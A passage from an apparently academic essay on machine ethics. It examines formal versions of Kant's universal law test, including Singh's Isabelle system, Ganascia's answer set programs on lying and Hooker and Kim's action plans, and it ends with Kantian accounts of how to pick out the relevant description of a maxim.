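The printed steps use the first, second and fifth assumptions and Kant's formula, but not the third or fourth. If we deleted every mention of lying and trust, the same steps would still show that the maxim is prohibited.

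This makes sense if we compare two of Singh's definitions. To will a maxim, a person must satisfy C → A(s) at every world. For the maxim to be well-formed, the same person must fail to satisfy C → A(s) at every world. Nobody can do both, and the consequences are serious:

1. Take any maxim that is well-formed for s. By definition, s does not will it.
2. It is therefore false that everyone wills it.
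3. A maxim is not universalizable if the following conditional is true: *if* everyone wills it, *then* it is not effective.
4. In classical logic, a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever the "then" part says. The maxim is therefore not universalizable.
5. By the axiom, the maxim is prohibited.

This argument doesn't depend on what the act is. It applies equally to a well-formed maxim of lying for money and one of carrying a neighbour's shopping. Logicians call a conditional like the one in step 4 vacuously true.

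Benzmüller and colleagues define φ → ψ as "not φ, or ψ" (material implication), which is false only when φ is true and ψ is false. If the arrow in Singh's formula has this usual meaning, a maxim is well-formed only if, at every world, the circumstances hold, the agent does not do the act and the goal does not come about. This is far stronger than Singh's explanation that being short of cash does not already include making a false promise. That explanation requires only *some* world where a person is short of cash and makes no false promise.

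The counterexample Nitpick found fits this reading, since its circumstances are true and its act and goal are false. But it contains only one world, where "some world" and "every world" are equivalent, so it doesn't show which version the software uses. Singh released her source code separately, and its definitions may differ from those in the paper. The assumptions missing from her printed proof are better evidence that the problem also affects the software.

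If it does, the results about jokes and the murderer are also in doubt. Both proofs assume that the agent's maxim is well-formed, so by the argument above the axiom prohibits the maxim. Yet Isabelle also proves that the maxim is permissible. If "permissible" means "not prohibited," the assumptions of each proof must contradict the axiom, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

### Repairing the definitions

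Two changes would restore the argument Singh describes. First, a maxim could count as well-formed if the circumstances hold without the act at some world, and without the goal at some world. Second, the system could check willing and effectiveness one world at a time. In a world where everyone wills the lie, everyone utters the falsehood, so nobody believes it and the goal fails. The system then prohibits the lie, and this time the prohibition follows from the definition of lying and the convention of trust.

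The second change also avoids an unwanted prohibition. The printed definition of effectiveness requires that the goal never come about unless the agent wills the maxim. Suppose I plan to eat an apple whenever I am hungry, in order to stop being hungry. In some other possible world I eat bread instead, and that also stops my hunger. My maxim is then not effective, so the system would prohibit eating the apple. This doesn't happen if we consider only worlds where everyone acts on the maxim.

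These repairs still don't prove that jokes are permissible. Singh's axiom prohibits maxims that are not universalizable, but it doesn't imply that universalizable maxims are permissible. A proof of permission would need a second axiom and the fact that a joke still amuses people when everyone tells it.

That fact is less obvious than it sounds. Under the convention of trust, we imagine everyone uttering the same false statement. We could add a convention of humour, that if everyone tells a certain joke, it amuses nobody. This has the same form as Singh's assumption about trust and seems no more controversial, but the repaired system would then prohibit telling the joke in order to amuse people. We could avoid this result by writing a broader maxim about telling some joke, but then the programmer is again choosing a description that gives the right answer.

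### One set of circumstances for everybody

Singh accepts that a maxim of lying for easy money passes the test if its circumstance is "my name is John Doe." Her definitions suggest that it fails, even after these repairs. Only the act has a blank for a person, so at any given world "my name is John Doe" is either true for everyone or false for everyone. At a world where it is true, everyone who wills the maxim lies, whatever their names are. Nobody believes them, so the system prohibits the maxim.

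The verdict is right, but the system reaches it only because it cannot represent a circumstance that applies to some people and not others. Consider the maxim "When it is my turn, I will speak, in order to be heard." When the system universalizes this maxim, everyone speaks during my turn instead of their own. If the system is also given the fact that nobody can be heard when everybody speaks, it would prohibit speaking in turn.

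A programmer could fix this by giving the circumstances a blank for a person as well. Each person would then speak on their own turn, and that maxim would pass. But John's maxim would pass too, because only people called John Doe would lie and people would still trust one another. A system that lets the circumstances vary from person to person needs another way to reject tailored maxims.

### What the eight tests measure

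Singh wrote eight tests, based on moral intuition and the philosophical literature, to evaluate her system. She ran them on the raw deontic logic, Kroy's version of Kant's formula and her own version.

| Test | Raw logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's formula adds something to the base logic | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| An obligation on one person applies to everyone | Fail | Pass | Pass |
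| Obligations never contradict one another | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Being obliged to do A and B is the same as being obliged to do A and obliged to do B | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Prohibits acts that are impossible to universalize | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Represents maxims | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Can prohibit conventional acts, such as false promising | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Can prohibit natural acts, such as murder | Fail | Fail | Pass |
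| **Total** | **0** | **2** | **8** |

Singh ran the tests while she was writing her system, an approach called test-driven development. This is a sensible way to write software, but it meant she could revise the system until it passed. The score of eight shows that the system meets the goals she set for it, but it is much weaker evidence of how the system would handle a maxim she had not considered. Kroy could not adapt his version to the tests, which were written decades later.

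The total also gives a misleading sense of scale, because the tests are not independent. Singh proves that any system that passes the fourth test also passes the third. The raw logic must fail the first test because it cannot be stronger than itself. Neither of the other versions takes a maxim as input, so neither could pass the test about representing maxims.

More seriously, none of the tests requires the system to permit anything. A system that prohibited every maxim would pass the three tests about prohibiting acts, and the printed definitions do prohibit every well-formed maxim. A test with an innocent maxim, such as helping a neighbour to save her a trip, would have exposed the problem. The system represents more of Kant's theory than Kroy's version does, and Singh calls its reasoning "more mature than anything previously automated" in her undergraduate thesis, but the tests cannot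 show that its verdicts are reliable.

### Ganascia's programs on lying

The French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia had worked on the murderer at the door problem 15 years earlier. In *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (2007), he wrote three short programs, based on Aristotle, Kant and Kant's contemporary Benjamin Constant. He used answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and the computer finds the sets of statements, called answer sets, that satisfy them all. In a companion article, *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming* (2007), he argued that this method would clarify the assumptions of ethical theories and let a computer work out their consequences.

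In the Aristotelian program, a person chooses the least unjust act. If the programmer says only that lying and murder are both bad, the person tells the truth in half of the answer sets and lies in the other half. If the programmer adds that lying is better than murder, the person lies in every answer set.

The Kantian program drops this ranking. It offers "I" two options when someone asks a question, telling the truth or telling a lie, and applies these rules:

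1. If I adopt one of the options, everyone may do the same.
2. I may not adopt both.
3. I do not trust anyone who adopts lying.
4. There must be at least one person I can trust.

If I adopt lying, everyone else does too, which leaves nobody to trust and breaks the fourth rule. The program therefore tells me to tell the truth, even to a murderer. (The printed version of the fourth rule actually asks for someone I do *not* trust, which would reverse the verdict. This is presumably a misprint, because it contradicts Ganascia's explanation.)

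The program universalizes, but it doesn't test a maxim the way Singh's system is meant to. Ganascia chose the two options in advance and wrote the requirement of trust by hand. The program cannot represent a further goal, such as amusing someone or protecting Sara, so it could not distinguish a joke from a lie.

The program also drops the circumstances of an action when it universalizes a maxim. Ganascia considers a man, Peter, who lies only when the truth could lead to a murder. If I adopted Peter's policy and had to use it, the program would record only that I had adopted lying in answer to a question. The first rule would then extend this to everyone, including people whose honest answers would put nobody in danger. The verdict against lying to the murderer depends on this loss of detail.

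Constant held that there are many moral principles and that we should apply the most specific one that fits. Ganascia's program for this view has the rule that one should tell the truth unless the listener does not deserve it, which is the case when the truth would lead to something worse than a lie. The program always recommends lying to the murderer. The three programs give different verdicts mainly because Ganascia wrote different principles into them. That is reasonable for comparing philosophers, but less helpful for a machine that has to work out which principle is right.

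*Rightful Machines* uses the same programming method but reads Kant, in his dispute with Constant, as defending a strict legal duty not to lie in settings such as a court or a police interview. On this reading, the closest modern case is perjury to protect an innocent person. The program starts with conflicting rules about truthful testimony and lies that prevent harm, and finds three consistent rulings: lying is forbidden, permitted or required. Someone with authority then has to decide which rule gets an exception.

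*Rightful Machines* also criticizes programs by the computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya for trolley problems, in which saving five people from a runaway trolley results in one other person's death. Their programs forbid intentional killing, but the programmers had already labelled each death as intentional or unintentional. Those labels determined the verdicts, much as "requires belief" is supposed to determine whether Singh's system prohibits a false statement or permits it as a joke.

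## Rules that limit what a maxim may contain

John Doe's false promise passes the universal law test when he includes his own name in the maxim. Singh suggests that future work find heuristics for identifying morally relevant circumstances. A rule about the form of a maxim would be simpler, and a program could apply it without having to determine which circumstances matter. Singh's requirement that maxims be well-formed is such a rule, but it doesn't exclude John Doe's maxim. It only prohibits circumstances that already contain the act or the goal, and "my name is John Doe" contains neither.

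A stronger rule could ban references to individuals, exclude circumstances, admit only the agent's own reasons, or keep only the details that made a difference to the agent's choice. To test these four rules fairly, we have to drop Olson's assumption that one lie anywhere destroys all trust, because under that assumption tailoring a maxim would never help.

### Banning names

The philosopher R. M. Hare held that anyone who makes a moral judgment about one case must make the same judgment about every case with the same universal properties. These are properties we can state without referring to a particular person, place or time. Marcus Singer defended a similar principle in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961), that what is right for one person must be right for any similar person in similar circumstances. Hare's version is easier to turn into a filter because a program can search a maxim for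 names and dates. To apply Singer's principle, a program would need rules for which similarities are relevant.

The ban removes "it is 3 March 2026" from John's maxim. His name is slightly harder to remove, because "my name is John Doe" could be true of many people. The rule therefore has to cover names that a maxim only mentions, as well as names it uses to refer to a particular person.

John can get around this by describing himself. Suppose he was born in a lighthouse on a leap day, and nobody else was. "When I need money and I was born in a lighthouse on a leap day, I will falsely promise to repay a loan" contains no name or date, but it applies only to John, so it passes for the same reason as the maxim of Parfit's wallet thief.

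A stricter ban on descriptions that fit only one person would remove details that matter. If a passenger collapses on a plane, "I am the only doctor on board" fits one person, and it is a very good reason for that person to help. The ban would also make John's maxim acceptable again if a second baby were born in a lighthouse, although nothing about his lie would have changed.

Hare's own theory has less trouble with rare descriptions. He would have John imagine being the lender and being lied to by someone born in a lighthouse on a leap day. John would presumably object to the lie, whether or not such a person exists. But changing places with the victim is the Golden Rule's method rather than Kant's, so a Kantian who borrows only the ban on names does not get this protection.

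The ban on names barely restricts honest people. A woman who visits her sister Ana in hospital can write "my sister" instead of "Ana," and her maxim works just as well. Unfortunately, John can also replace his name with a description, so the ban doesn't stop him.

### Leaving out the circumstances

Olson agrees that context matters in moral reasoning and plans to look for a safe way to include it. For now, his maxims contain only an act and a purpose, so John has no obvious place to put his name or his birth. His maxim is then just to make a false promise to get money, which fails the universal law test.

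Olson's example of the surgeon shows what this costs. Karli operates on Jan, a willing patient, to save her life. We would normally want to know that Jan needs the operation, that she has agreed to it and that Karli is a surgeon. If we leave out all of this, we could write Karli's maxim as

For(Does(karli, operateOn(jan)), Alive(jan))

Karli would have the same maxim if Jan had refused the operation, so the test has to give the same verdict in both cases. Olson argues that cutting a *willing* patient would still save lives if everyone did it. But Jan's willingness is a circumstance, and Olson has brought it back as part of the act.

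The missing circumstances also affect the universal law. Jan's name appears in the purpose, so Olson's rule for universalizing produces

∀a₁, a₂ [ Wills(a₁, Alive(a₂)) → Does(a₁, operateOn(a₂)) ]

Under this law, everyone who wants someone to live operates on that person, so Jan's brother and friends all operate on her, whether or not they have any training. If we add the reasonable background fact that surgery does not save a patient whose relatives are also operating on her, Karli's maxim fails and the system forbids life-saving surgery.

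Karli could write her training into the act by calling it "operate as a qualified surgeon," but this doesn't help. The law requires everyone who shares her purpose to do the whole act, so Jan's brother would have to operate as a qualified surgeon. If her training were written as a circumstance instead, the law would apply only to surgeons.

A detail in the purpose does limit who the law applies to. John could make his false promise in order to get money for a birthday party in the lighthouse where he was born on a leap day. The universal law then covers only people who want money for such a party. There are hardly any of them, so lenders keep trusting borrowers and the maxim passes. The rule against circumstances therefore doesn't keep odd details out of the maxim, because John can put them in the purpose.

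### Admitting only the agent's reasons

A more promising approach comes from Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. Instead of maxims they test *action plans*, which state the conditions that an agent takes as sufficient reason for an action. In their example, a customer finds watches in an open display case, sees no guards or cameras, and steals one. The plan is

C₁ ∧ C₂ ⇒ A

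C₁ is "I would like to have a new watch," C₂ is "I can get away with stealing one," and A is the theft. The double arrow means the customer regards these conditions as sufficient reason to steal. Hooker and Kim distinguish such reasons from psychological causes, so the customer's bad mood does not belong in the plan unless the customer thinks it helps justify the theft.

Their generalization principle requires an agent to be able to believe rationally that the reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons did the same thing. In logical notation, agent a's plan is generalizable only if

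◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x( C(x) ⇒ A(x) ) )

P(S) means that S is physically possible, and ◇S means that it would not be irrational for the agent to believe S. The plan therefore passes only if the customer can rationally believe that a world is possible in which the reasons apply, the customer steals, and everyone else has adopted the same plan. Shops in that world would lock up their watches and install security systems, so the customer could no longer get away with stealing, which would make C₂ false. The plan therefore fails.

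Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, print the principle with subscripts that show whose beliefs and reasons are involved:

◇ₐP( ∀x( C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) ) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

They also replace "only if" with "if and only if," as Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) had already done in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*. When we fill in a particular plan, the formula becomes what they call a test proposition, and we use evidence about the world to judge whether it is true. For the theft, they suggest asking shop owners how they would react if stealing became widespread. They say they are only borrowing logical notation and do not define a deductive system, so a computer would need more than this formula to reach a verdict.

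The formula is also too easy to satisfy if read literally. It is physically possible that only one person wants a watch, even if everyone adopts the customer's plan. The shop would then have little reason to hire guards, and the theft would succeed. Hooker and Kim avoid this by pointing out that many customers would like a new watch. P therefore has to mean something like "possible given how many people are in this situation," and somebody must supply that background fact too.

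Hooker and Kim address over-specific reasons by requiring an action plan to be *maximal*, meaning as general as possible while still describing the agent's reasoning accurately. They imagine an ambulance driver who turns on the siren and lights in heavy traffic, with no medical emergency, because he is late for an appointment with his boss. If his plan mentions the appointment, it seems to pass, because ambulance drivers are rarely late to see their bosses and the city would not bother to stop them.

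But suppose the driver would also use the siren if he were late to pick up his children from day care. Then the appointment was not really part of his reasoning. His reasons were that it was important to be on time, that he would be late without the siren, and that he could get away with it. If every ambulance driver acted on those reasons, the city would start monitoring them, so the plan fails. We can state the rule like this:

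If C ⇒ A is one of the agent's action plans, then the agent has no plan C′ ⇒ A with a narrower condition C′, meaning one that implies C but is not implied by C.

C′ is the narrower set of conditions. Once we know that John would make a false promise whenever he needs money and can get it that way, we can reject the versions of his maxim that add his name or the lighthouse. We only have to decide what John regards as a sufficient reason, not whether names matter morally. So Hooker and Kim say that their approach calls on human judgment "only in matters of fact."

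It can be hard to tell which conditions belong in an agent's plan. Hooker and Kim's 2018 plan is about a watch, while Kim and colleagues write "an item on display in a shop," because the item's being a watch plays no part in the justification. The shop might not matter either. A thief who would also take a phone from an unlocked car has a broader plan than one who steals only from shops. The formal rule requires us to discard the narrower plan once we have the broader one, but it doesn't include a way to find the broader one. Hooker and Kim leave that to humans. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, objects that a machine applying the principle would need to understand an agent's psychology, because it would have to understand which conditions the agent takes to justify an action.

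In one case the broader plan is easy to find. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, describe a self-driving ambulance with separate instructions for each pair of locations and each time of day. One instruction might be to use the siren for a nonemergency trip from X to Y between 9 and 10 am if that would be faster. With 20 locations and 24 hours, there would be 9,120 instructions. Each passes the universal law test because it applies rarely, but together they make the ambulance use its siren on every nonemergency trip where this saves time. Hooker and Kim reply that the designer's real reason is to transport patients faster, and a plan based on that reason fails the test. A programmer could discover the broader plan by combining the instructions, but John has only one maxim, and his other plans are not written down.

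### Sincere reasons that give the wrong verdict

Maximality also doesn't exclude strange conditions that are part of a person's real reasons. Suppose John was born in a lighthouse on a leap day, sincerely believes that such people are exempt from ordinary debts, and would never lie to a lender otherwise. His maximal plan then includes the circumstances of his birth. The plan passes the test because it applies only to him, even though his lender still loses the money.

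The rule can also make a test too strict. Kim and colleagues consider an ambulance driver who uses the siren whenever it gets the ambulance to its destination sooner. If every ambulance did this on every trip, other drivers would learn to ignore sirens, so the plan fails. Suppose this driver picks up a patient having a heart attack. The narrower plan of using the siren when someone's life is in danger would pass, but the rule doesn't let us test it because it isn't his plan. The test therefore forbids him to use the siren, even for this patient.

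Parfit raised this problem with his egoist who repays a debt. Hooker has since stressed, in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), that the principle judges an action together with its rationale. On this view, the driver can act rightly by using the siren for a better reason. That is sensible advice for the driver, but a dispatcher deciding whether the siren should be on needs a verdict about the siren, and the driver's character seems irrelevant to that.

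Hooker also thinks that context-dependent ethical exceptions do not require anything like the default logic Powers suggested, because the context is already among the agent's reasons. An ambulance driver who uses the siren only in emergencies has a different plan from one who uses it to get to meetings, so the principle can permit one plan and forbid the other.

Relevant exceptions still depend on how someone words the reason. In their 2019 article, Hooker and Kim discuss the employees in an Amsterdam office building who told the Nazi police that they did not know where Anne Frank and her family were, though the family was hiding in the building. Hooker and Kim describe the reason for the lie as avoiding tipping off the police. Even if everyone with that reason lied and the police stopped believing such answers, the lie would still avoid tipping them off, so it passes the universal law test.

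But the employees presumably also wanted the police to leave without searching the building. If we write that as the reason, the plan fails because the lie would stop working once the police expected it. Both descriptions seem true, and neither contains a detail added to get a particular verdict. The requirement of maximality does not obviously favour either, since avoiding a tip-off and preventing a search are different aims.

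### Keeping only what made a difference

Hooker and Kim also require each reason to be individually necessary, so that without it the agent might not act. Their question about the day-care trip suggests a separate filter that doesn't rely on what agents say about their reasons. For each detail in the maxim, we imagine the same case without it, and we remove the detail if the agent would still have made the same choice. John would have lied even if his name had been James, so we remove his name, and we remove the lighthouse for the same reason.

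This filter has trouble with people who fail to notice something important. Suppose Tom lives in a block of flats and the power goes out. He runs a petrol generator in the basement to keep his food cold, and it never occurs to him that carbon monoxide might reach the people asleep upstairs. He would have done the same if the generator had produced no fumes, so the filter removes the fumes from his maxim and leaves "When the power is out, I will run a generator in the basement, in order to keep my food cold." Everyone's food would stay cold if everyone did this, so there is no practical contradiction.

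Hoesch and Sticker's reply about the moving finger would also work here, but only if someone put back the fact about fumes that the filter had removed.

Suppose a neighbour knows about the fumes but runs a generator anyway because he doesn't care. He would have made the same choice without the fumes, so the filter leaves him with the same harmless-looking maxim as Tom. The fumes would remain in the maxim of someone who ran the generator to poison people. The filter removes any risk the agent ignores, and ignoring a risk is often what the agent did wrong. Requiring a plan to contain only the agent's reasons also leaves out the fumes in Tom's case, since he never considered them. O'Neill's *A solution to the problem of relevant descriptions* (2014) also relies on the maxim the agent really holds, so cases like Tom's matter for her account.

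The filter can also keep too much. Suppose John would have stayed at home if it had rained, and would have missed the lender if his bus had been late. The dry weather and the punctual bus made a difference to what he did, so both remain in his maxim. Enough such accidents could make the maxim as rare as the one about the lighthouse, even if John didn't try to tailor it. Hooker and Kim's distinction between reasons and causes would remove them, so it is better to use the filter alongside their rule than instead of it.

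Another difficulty arises when an agent has more than one sufficient reason. Say John owes rent and a dentist's bill, and either debt alone would have led him to lie. If we test each debt separately against the original case, we remove both, because the other debt would still have led him to lie. His maxim then no longer mentions any need for money. If we instead remove one debt before testing the other, the second stays, so the maxim depends on which debt we test first. "I need money" would be a better description than either debt, but a filter that only removes details cannot produce it.

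Finally, an agent can *make* an irrelevant detail matter. Suppose John decides to toss a coin ten times before he asks for a loan, and to make a false promise only if it lands heads every time. He sticks to this, so the coin makes a difference to whether he lies. Getting ten heads is also one of his conditions for lying, and it doesn't refer to any individual. If everyone in need followed the same policy, about one in 1,024 would lie. Lenders would hardly notice, so the maxim would pass, even though John still deceives the lender if he gets ten heads.

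### The four rules compared

We can now run each rule on the same maxims:

- **Name:** When I need money and my name is John Doe, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, in order to get the money.
- **Lighthouse:** When I need money and I was born in a lighthouse on a leap day, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, in order to get the money.
- **Emergency:** When a patient's life is in danger, I will use the ambulance's siren, in order to arrive sooner.

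The false promises should fail the universal law test, and the ambulance driver's use of the siren should pass. The table assumes that John would have lied whatever his name and place of birth, and that the driver uses the siren only in emergencies.

| Rule | Name | Lighthouse | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Passes (wrong) | Passes (wrong) | Passes (right) |
| No references to individuals | Fails (right) | Passes (wrong) | Passes (right) |
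| No circumstances | Fails (right) | Fails (right) | Fails (wrong) |
| Only the agent's reasons, in their most general form | Fails (right) | Fails (right) | Passes (right) |
| Only details that made a difference | Fails (right) | Fails (right) | Passes (right) |

The rules about reasons and differences get every case right, but only because of what we assumed about John and the driver. If John sincerely thinks that his birth excuses him and would not have lied without that excuse, his lighthouse maxim passes under both rules. If the driver would have used the siren anyway to get to a meeting, both rules remove the emergency from his maxim and forbid him to use the siren for a dying patient.

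Combining the rules does not solve the problem. John's policy of tossing coins passes every rule except the one against circumstances, and that rule also excludes the siren from the driver's maxim. The driver could make his maxim pass by changing its goal from arriving sooner to saving a life in danger, but John used the same trick to pay for his birthday party.

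## Whether Kantians have a method for finding the right maxim

Most Kantians who have written about the relevant-description problem address it without formal filters. Some argue that an agent already has a maxim and only has to be honest about it. Others rely on upbringing, or on another of Kant's formulas, to show what belongs in the maxim.

### The principle the agent really acts on

In *Acting on Principle* (1975), O'Neill argues that Kant's formula already specifies which description to use. It requires people to act only on certain maxims, and a maxim is the principle on which someone acts or proposes to act. John Doe must therefore test the maxim he actually has, rather than choose among the four that fit his false promise. Timmons (1997), in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, quotes her claim that the categorical imperative "incorporates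 a solution to the problem of relevant descriptions."

Her answer relies on the difference between a principle that fits what someone does and a principle that guides it. *On the Expressive Limits of Kant's Universalizability Tests* defends this difference by comparing maxims to beliefs. Someone who believes that it is raining need not believe that either it is raining or the bus is late, although the second statement follows from the first. Similarly, John's behaviour fits a maxim of uttering certain words, but it doesn't follow that he is guided by it.

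O'Neill's answer specifies which maxim to test, but not how anyone can identify it. Suppose Helen hires her nephew over a better-qualified stranger. She tells herself that her maxim is to hire whoever will get on with the team, but she would have found some reason to hire him whatever the team was like. On O'Neill's view, the universal law test applies to Helen's policy of favouring relatives, but Helen tests the maxim about the team, and it passes.

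*Maxims* (2024) compares maxims to causal laws of nature that apply only to the agent responsible for them, and argues that this explains why we have limited access to our own. If that is right, Helen might learn more about her maxim by looking at the list of people she has hired than by asking herself why she hired them. This method is useful, but it can't guide her first appointment because she has no earlier hires to examine.

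Tom, who ran a generator in his basement without thinking of the fumes, wasn't deceiving himself, and his real maxim looks harmless. O'Neill partly accepts this result. She distinguishes contexts of action, where a person is deciding what to do, from contexts of assessment, where someone judges the act from an idealized point of view. She claims only that Kant's theory gives adequate guidance in contexts of action. An agent who has carefully vetted a maxim can do no more, so the theory shows people "how to decide rightly rather than whether actions are right."

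Timmons calls an act weakly subjectively right if the agent honestly believes it is right, and strongly subjectively right if that belief is also rational. Tom's act is right in the weak sense but probably not in the strong sense, because someone who runs an engine indoors ought to think about the exhaust.

O'Neill suggests that agents check their maxims for ignorance, bias and self-deception. But as Timmons points out, only some ignorance matters. Tom also didn't know what his nerve cells were doing when he pulled the starter cord, and nobody would blame him for that. To tell him which facts to check, we need an account of which facts are morally relevant, and O'Neill's 1975 solution was meant to do without one.

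Her solution also gives little help to people judging someone else. *Maxims and virtues* (2002) describes the maxim as the supposed target of all moral assessment in Kantian psychology, whether before or after the act. Tom's neighbours might accept that he decided in good faith, but a neighbour who wakes up with a headache and wants to know whether Tom may keep the generator running needs a verdict on the act.

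Even an agent with perfect self-knowledge may have to consider maxims that she does not hold. To find out what is obligatory, O'Neill tests a maxim together with its *contrary*, a maxim whose universal law could not be true at the same time as the first maxim's. If the first maxim passes and its contrary fails, acting on the first is obligatory. If both pass, acting on either is merely permissible.

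*On the Expressive Limits of Kant's Universalizability Tests* derives a contradiction from these rules. Take three maxims: becoming a doctor and not an engineer, becoming an engineer and not a doctor, and becoming a serial criminal and neither a doctor nor an engineer. When we compare the doctor maxim with the engineer maxim, both pass, so becoming a doctor is optional. When we compare it with the criminal maxim, only the doctor maxim passes, so becoming a doctor is obligatory. We could require *every* contrary to fail before we call a maxim obligatory, but each maxim has infinitely many contraries, so nobody can test them all.

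### Maxims as policies of life

Perhaps we should not look for a maxim in the description of a single act. Rüdiger Bittner argued in 1974 that maxims are rules of life, which express how a person wants to live. O'Neill took a similar view in a 1989 essay that treats maxims as fundamental intentions guiding more specific ones. For example, a host might offer a visitor coffee, look for a clean cup and turn down the radio. He intends each of these acts, but his maxim is to make visitors welcome.

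This view excludes some of the stranger candidate maxims, such as those about saying "I will pay you back by June" or about what to do on 3 March 2026, because nobody organizes a life around them. It also fits how we talk about character, since we learn more about John from his attitude to other people's trust than from the wording of one promise.

The same lie might still come from several policies. John's could be to lie for money when he needs it, to take advantage of trusting people, or to put himself first. Timmons objects that O'Neill's later view leaves it unclear how to find the right level of generality. The level we choose can determine whether we say that John violated a strict duty or a wide one, because a policy of making false promises for money produces a contradiction in conception, whereas a policy of putting oneself first most naturally produces a contradiction in the will.

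Philosophers also disagree about what a maxim is. Kahn cites Patricia Kitcher's *What Is a Maxim?* (2003) for the debate about the general properties of maxims. He lists separate debates about how specific a maxim can be, what form it should take, and whether people always act on one. The last question matters here because someone who has never borrowed before and lies on impulse may have no policy about promises. We could invent a policy that fits the lie, but then we would be choosing a description again.

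### Rawls's sincere and rational agent

In his lectures on Kant, Rawls avoids the problem of dishonest maxims by assuming that the maxim at the first step is sincere, meaning that it reflects the agent's actual reasons. He also assumes that it is rational given the agent's situation, desires and beliefs.

According to Kahn, Rawls also wants the maxim to include an "unless" clause for exceptions. The next two steps turn the maxim into a law of nature for everyone. In the fourth step, we add this law to the existing laws of nature and determine whether an agent can coherently will the result.

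The "unless" clause lets honest people include exceptions in their maxims. A borrower can plan to repay a loan on Friday unless someone needs urgent medical care. But John can use the same clause to exempt himself, by writing that he will repay his loans unless he was born in a lighthouse on a leap day.

The sincerity assumption excludes this maxim if John made up the exception to pass the test. If he sincerely believes that his birthplace exempts him, we could exclude the maxim by calling the belief irrational. But to explain why it is irrational, we would probably have to say that where a person was born has nothing to do with whether they should repay a loan. That is a judgment about moral relevance, which the agent was supposed to supply to the procedure.

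Rawls also has an ideal agent apply the test. She considers true human needs and may use only limited information. These conditions apply at the fourth step, after someone has written the maxim, so they don't help anyone write it.

Kahn also objects to Rawls's ideal agent because people's beliefs affect what they can will. Rawls works out what the ideal agent could will and then extends the verdict to everyone who holds the same maxim. Kahn thinks that perpetual motion machines are impossible, so he cannot will a maxim of building one, but an inventor who believes in them can. If Kant's formula is about what each person can will, the verdict for the ideal agent may not apply to the inventor.

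### Herman's rules of moral salience

Herman thinks agents need some moral knowledge before they can use the test. Her rules of moral salience, which people usually learn in childhood, alert them to "moral danger." Suppose a woman who has learned these rules is about to deceive a lender. She ignores his tie but notices that he is relying on something false. She includes the lie in her maxim because it worried her.

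This seems to match how people deliberate. People don't usually test a maxim before choosing a soup, because nothing about the choice suggests that it needs justification. It also helps with the neighbour who knew about the generator's fumes but didn't care. We can say that his maxim should have mentioned the danger to the people upstairs, and that a better upbringing would have made him notice it.

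Herman maintains that her rules do not generate duties. They identify the lie as something that needs justification, and the universal law test then determines whether the agent may tell it. O'Neill (2004) doubts that Herman can keep these two roles separate. She thinks Herman is torn between treating the rules as preparation for the test and as an independent basis for moral judgment. If they are independent, the categorical imperative becomes less important and perhaps redundant. Herman's descriptions of the rules suggest the same difficulty. O'Neill quotes her calling them "pre-procedural moral rules," while Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, quotes her saying that they are "not themselves moral rules."

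Two people might apply the universal law test perfectly and still reach different verdicts, entirely because of what their parents taught them. For example, one family might teach its daughter that lying to anybody is serious, while another teaches its daughter that only lies to relatives matter. If each daughter grows up and deceives a stranger to get a loan, the first describes what she is doing as a false promise and the second describes it as talking someone into a deal.

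O'Neill asks what shows that rules of moral salience pick out the morally relevant descriptions. She asks the same about the trained capacity to read the details of a situation, which the philosopher John McDowell relies on.

Herman replies by grounding her rules of salience in what Kant calls the fact of reason, which she understands as our consciousness of ourselves as moral agents. This would allow her to criticize the second family, since a stranger is a moral agent too. Vaccarino Bremner objects that when Kant introduces the fact of reason, he turns immediately to the Formula of Universal Law. Kant may therefore mean that the formula *is* the moral law. If so, Herman would be grounding the rules in the same formula that depends on them.

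That objection matters more to an interpreter of Kant than to someone looking for a workable theory. Herman could say that a person's interests are relevant because that person is a moral agent, even if Kant did not mean this in the passage she cites. But then respect for moral agents would play a large part in determining the maxim.

In *Rethinking our Maxims*, Brewer (2001) agrees that nobody could be virtuous without internalized patterns of awareness, but argues that Kantians have not recognized the far-reaching consequences of this. The second daughter's case also raises Brewer's question of how far our moral responsibility extends. She didn't choose her upbringing, so it is not obvious how much we should blame her for failing to notice the lie.

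### Schumski's dilemma

Schumski's *The Problem of Relevant Descriptions and the Scope of Moral Principles* (2017) extends the worry about Herman to every solution of this kind. The Formula of Universal Law seems to need an account of moral sensibility, the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation. Schumski argues that no account can meet this need without making the formula superfluous.

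If a person's sensibility picks out false promises because they are wrong, the person has already judged them wrong before testing the maxim. If it picks them out for some other reason, we need to know why it would reliably find the facts that matter.

A defender of Herman might reply that someone who notices the relevant facts still has to reach a verdict. Suppose a nurse cares for a man with dementia who keeps asking for his dead wife. Telling him that she is out would be a lie, but it would spare him from grieving again every afternoon. The nurse can see that both facts matter without knowing what to do. The universal law test might then help her, because the lie would probably still comfort such patients if every nurse told it.

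This reply is fairly convincing in hard cases but less so in easy ones, such as John's false promise, where noticing the relevant fact is much closer to knowing that the act is wrong. The reply also requires the alarm to go off for everything that matters, because a fact that the nurse leaves out of her maxim cannot affect the result of the test.

Schumski proposes to dissolve the problem by treating the Formula of Universal Law as Kant's account of moral sensibility. On this view, being troubled by the false promise is already a way of applying the formula, so a person doesn't first notice the relevant facts and then apply the formula to them.

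Her proposal requires her to reject the common view that a principle is universal because it covers every act of the kind it names. On that view, a principle about false promises covers every false promise, so much depends on how we name the kind. If we reject this view, the name presumably matters less. Her proposal removes the gap between noticing and testing, but also the separate first step that people wanted a method for.

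### Timmons on what makes an act right

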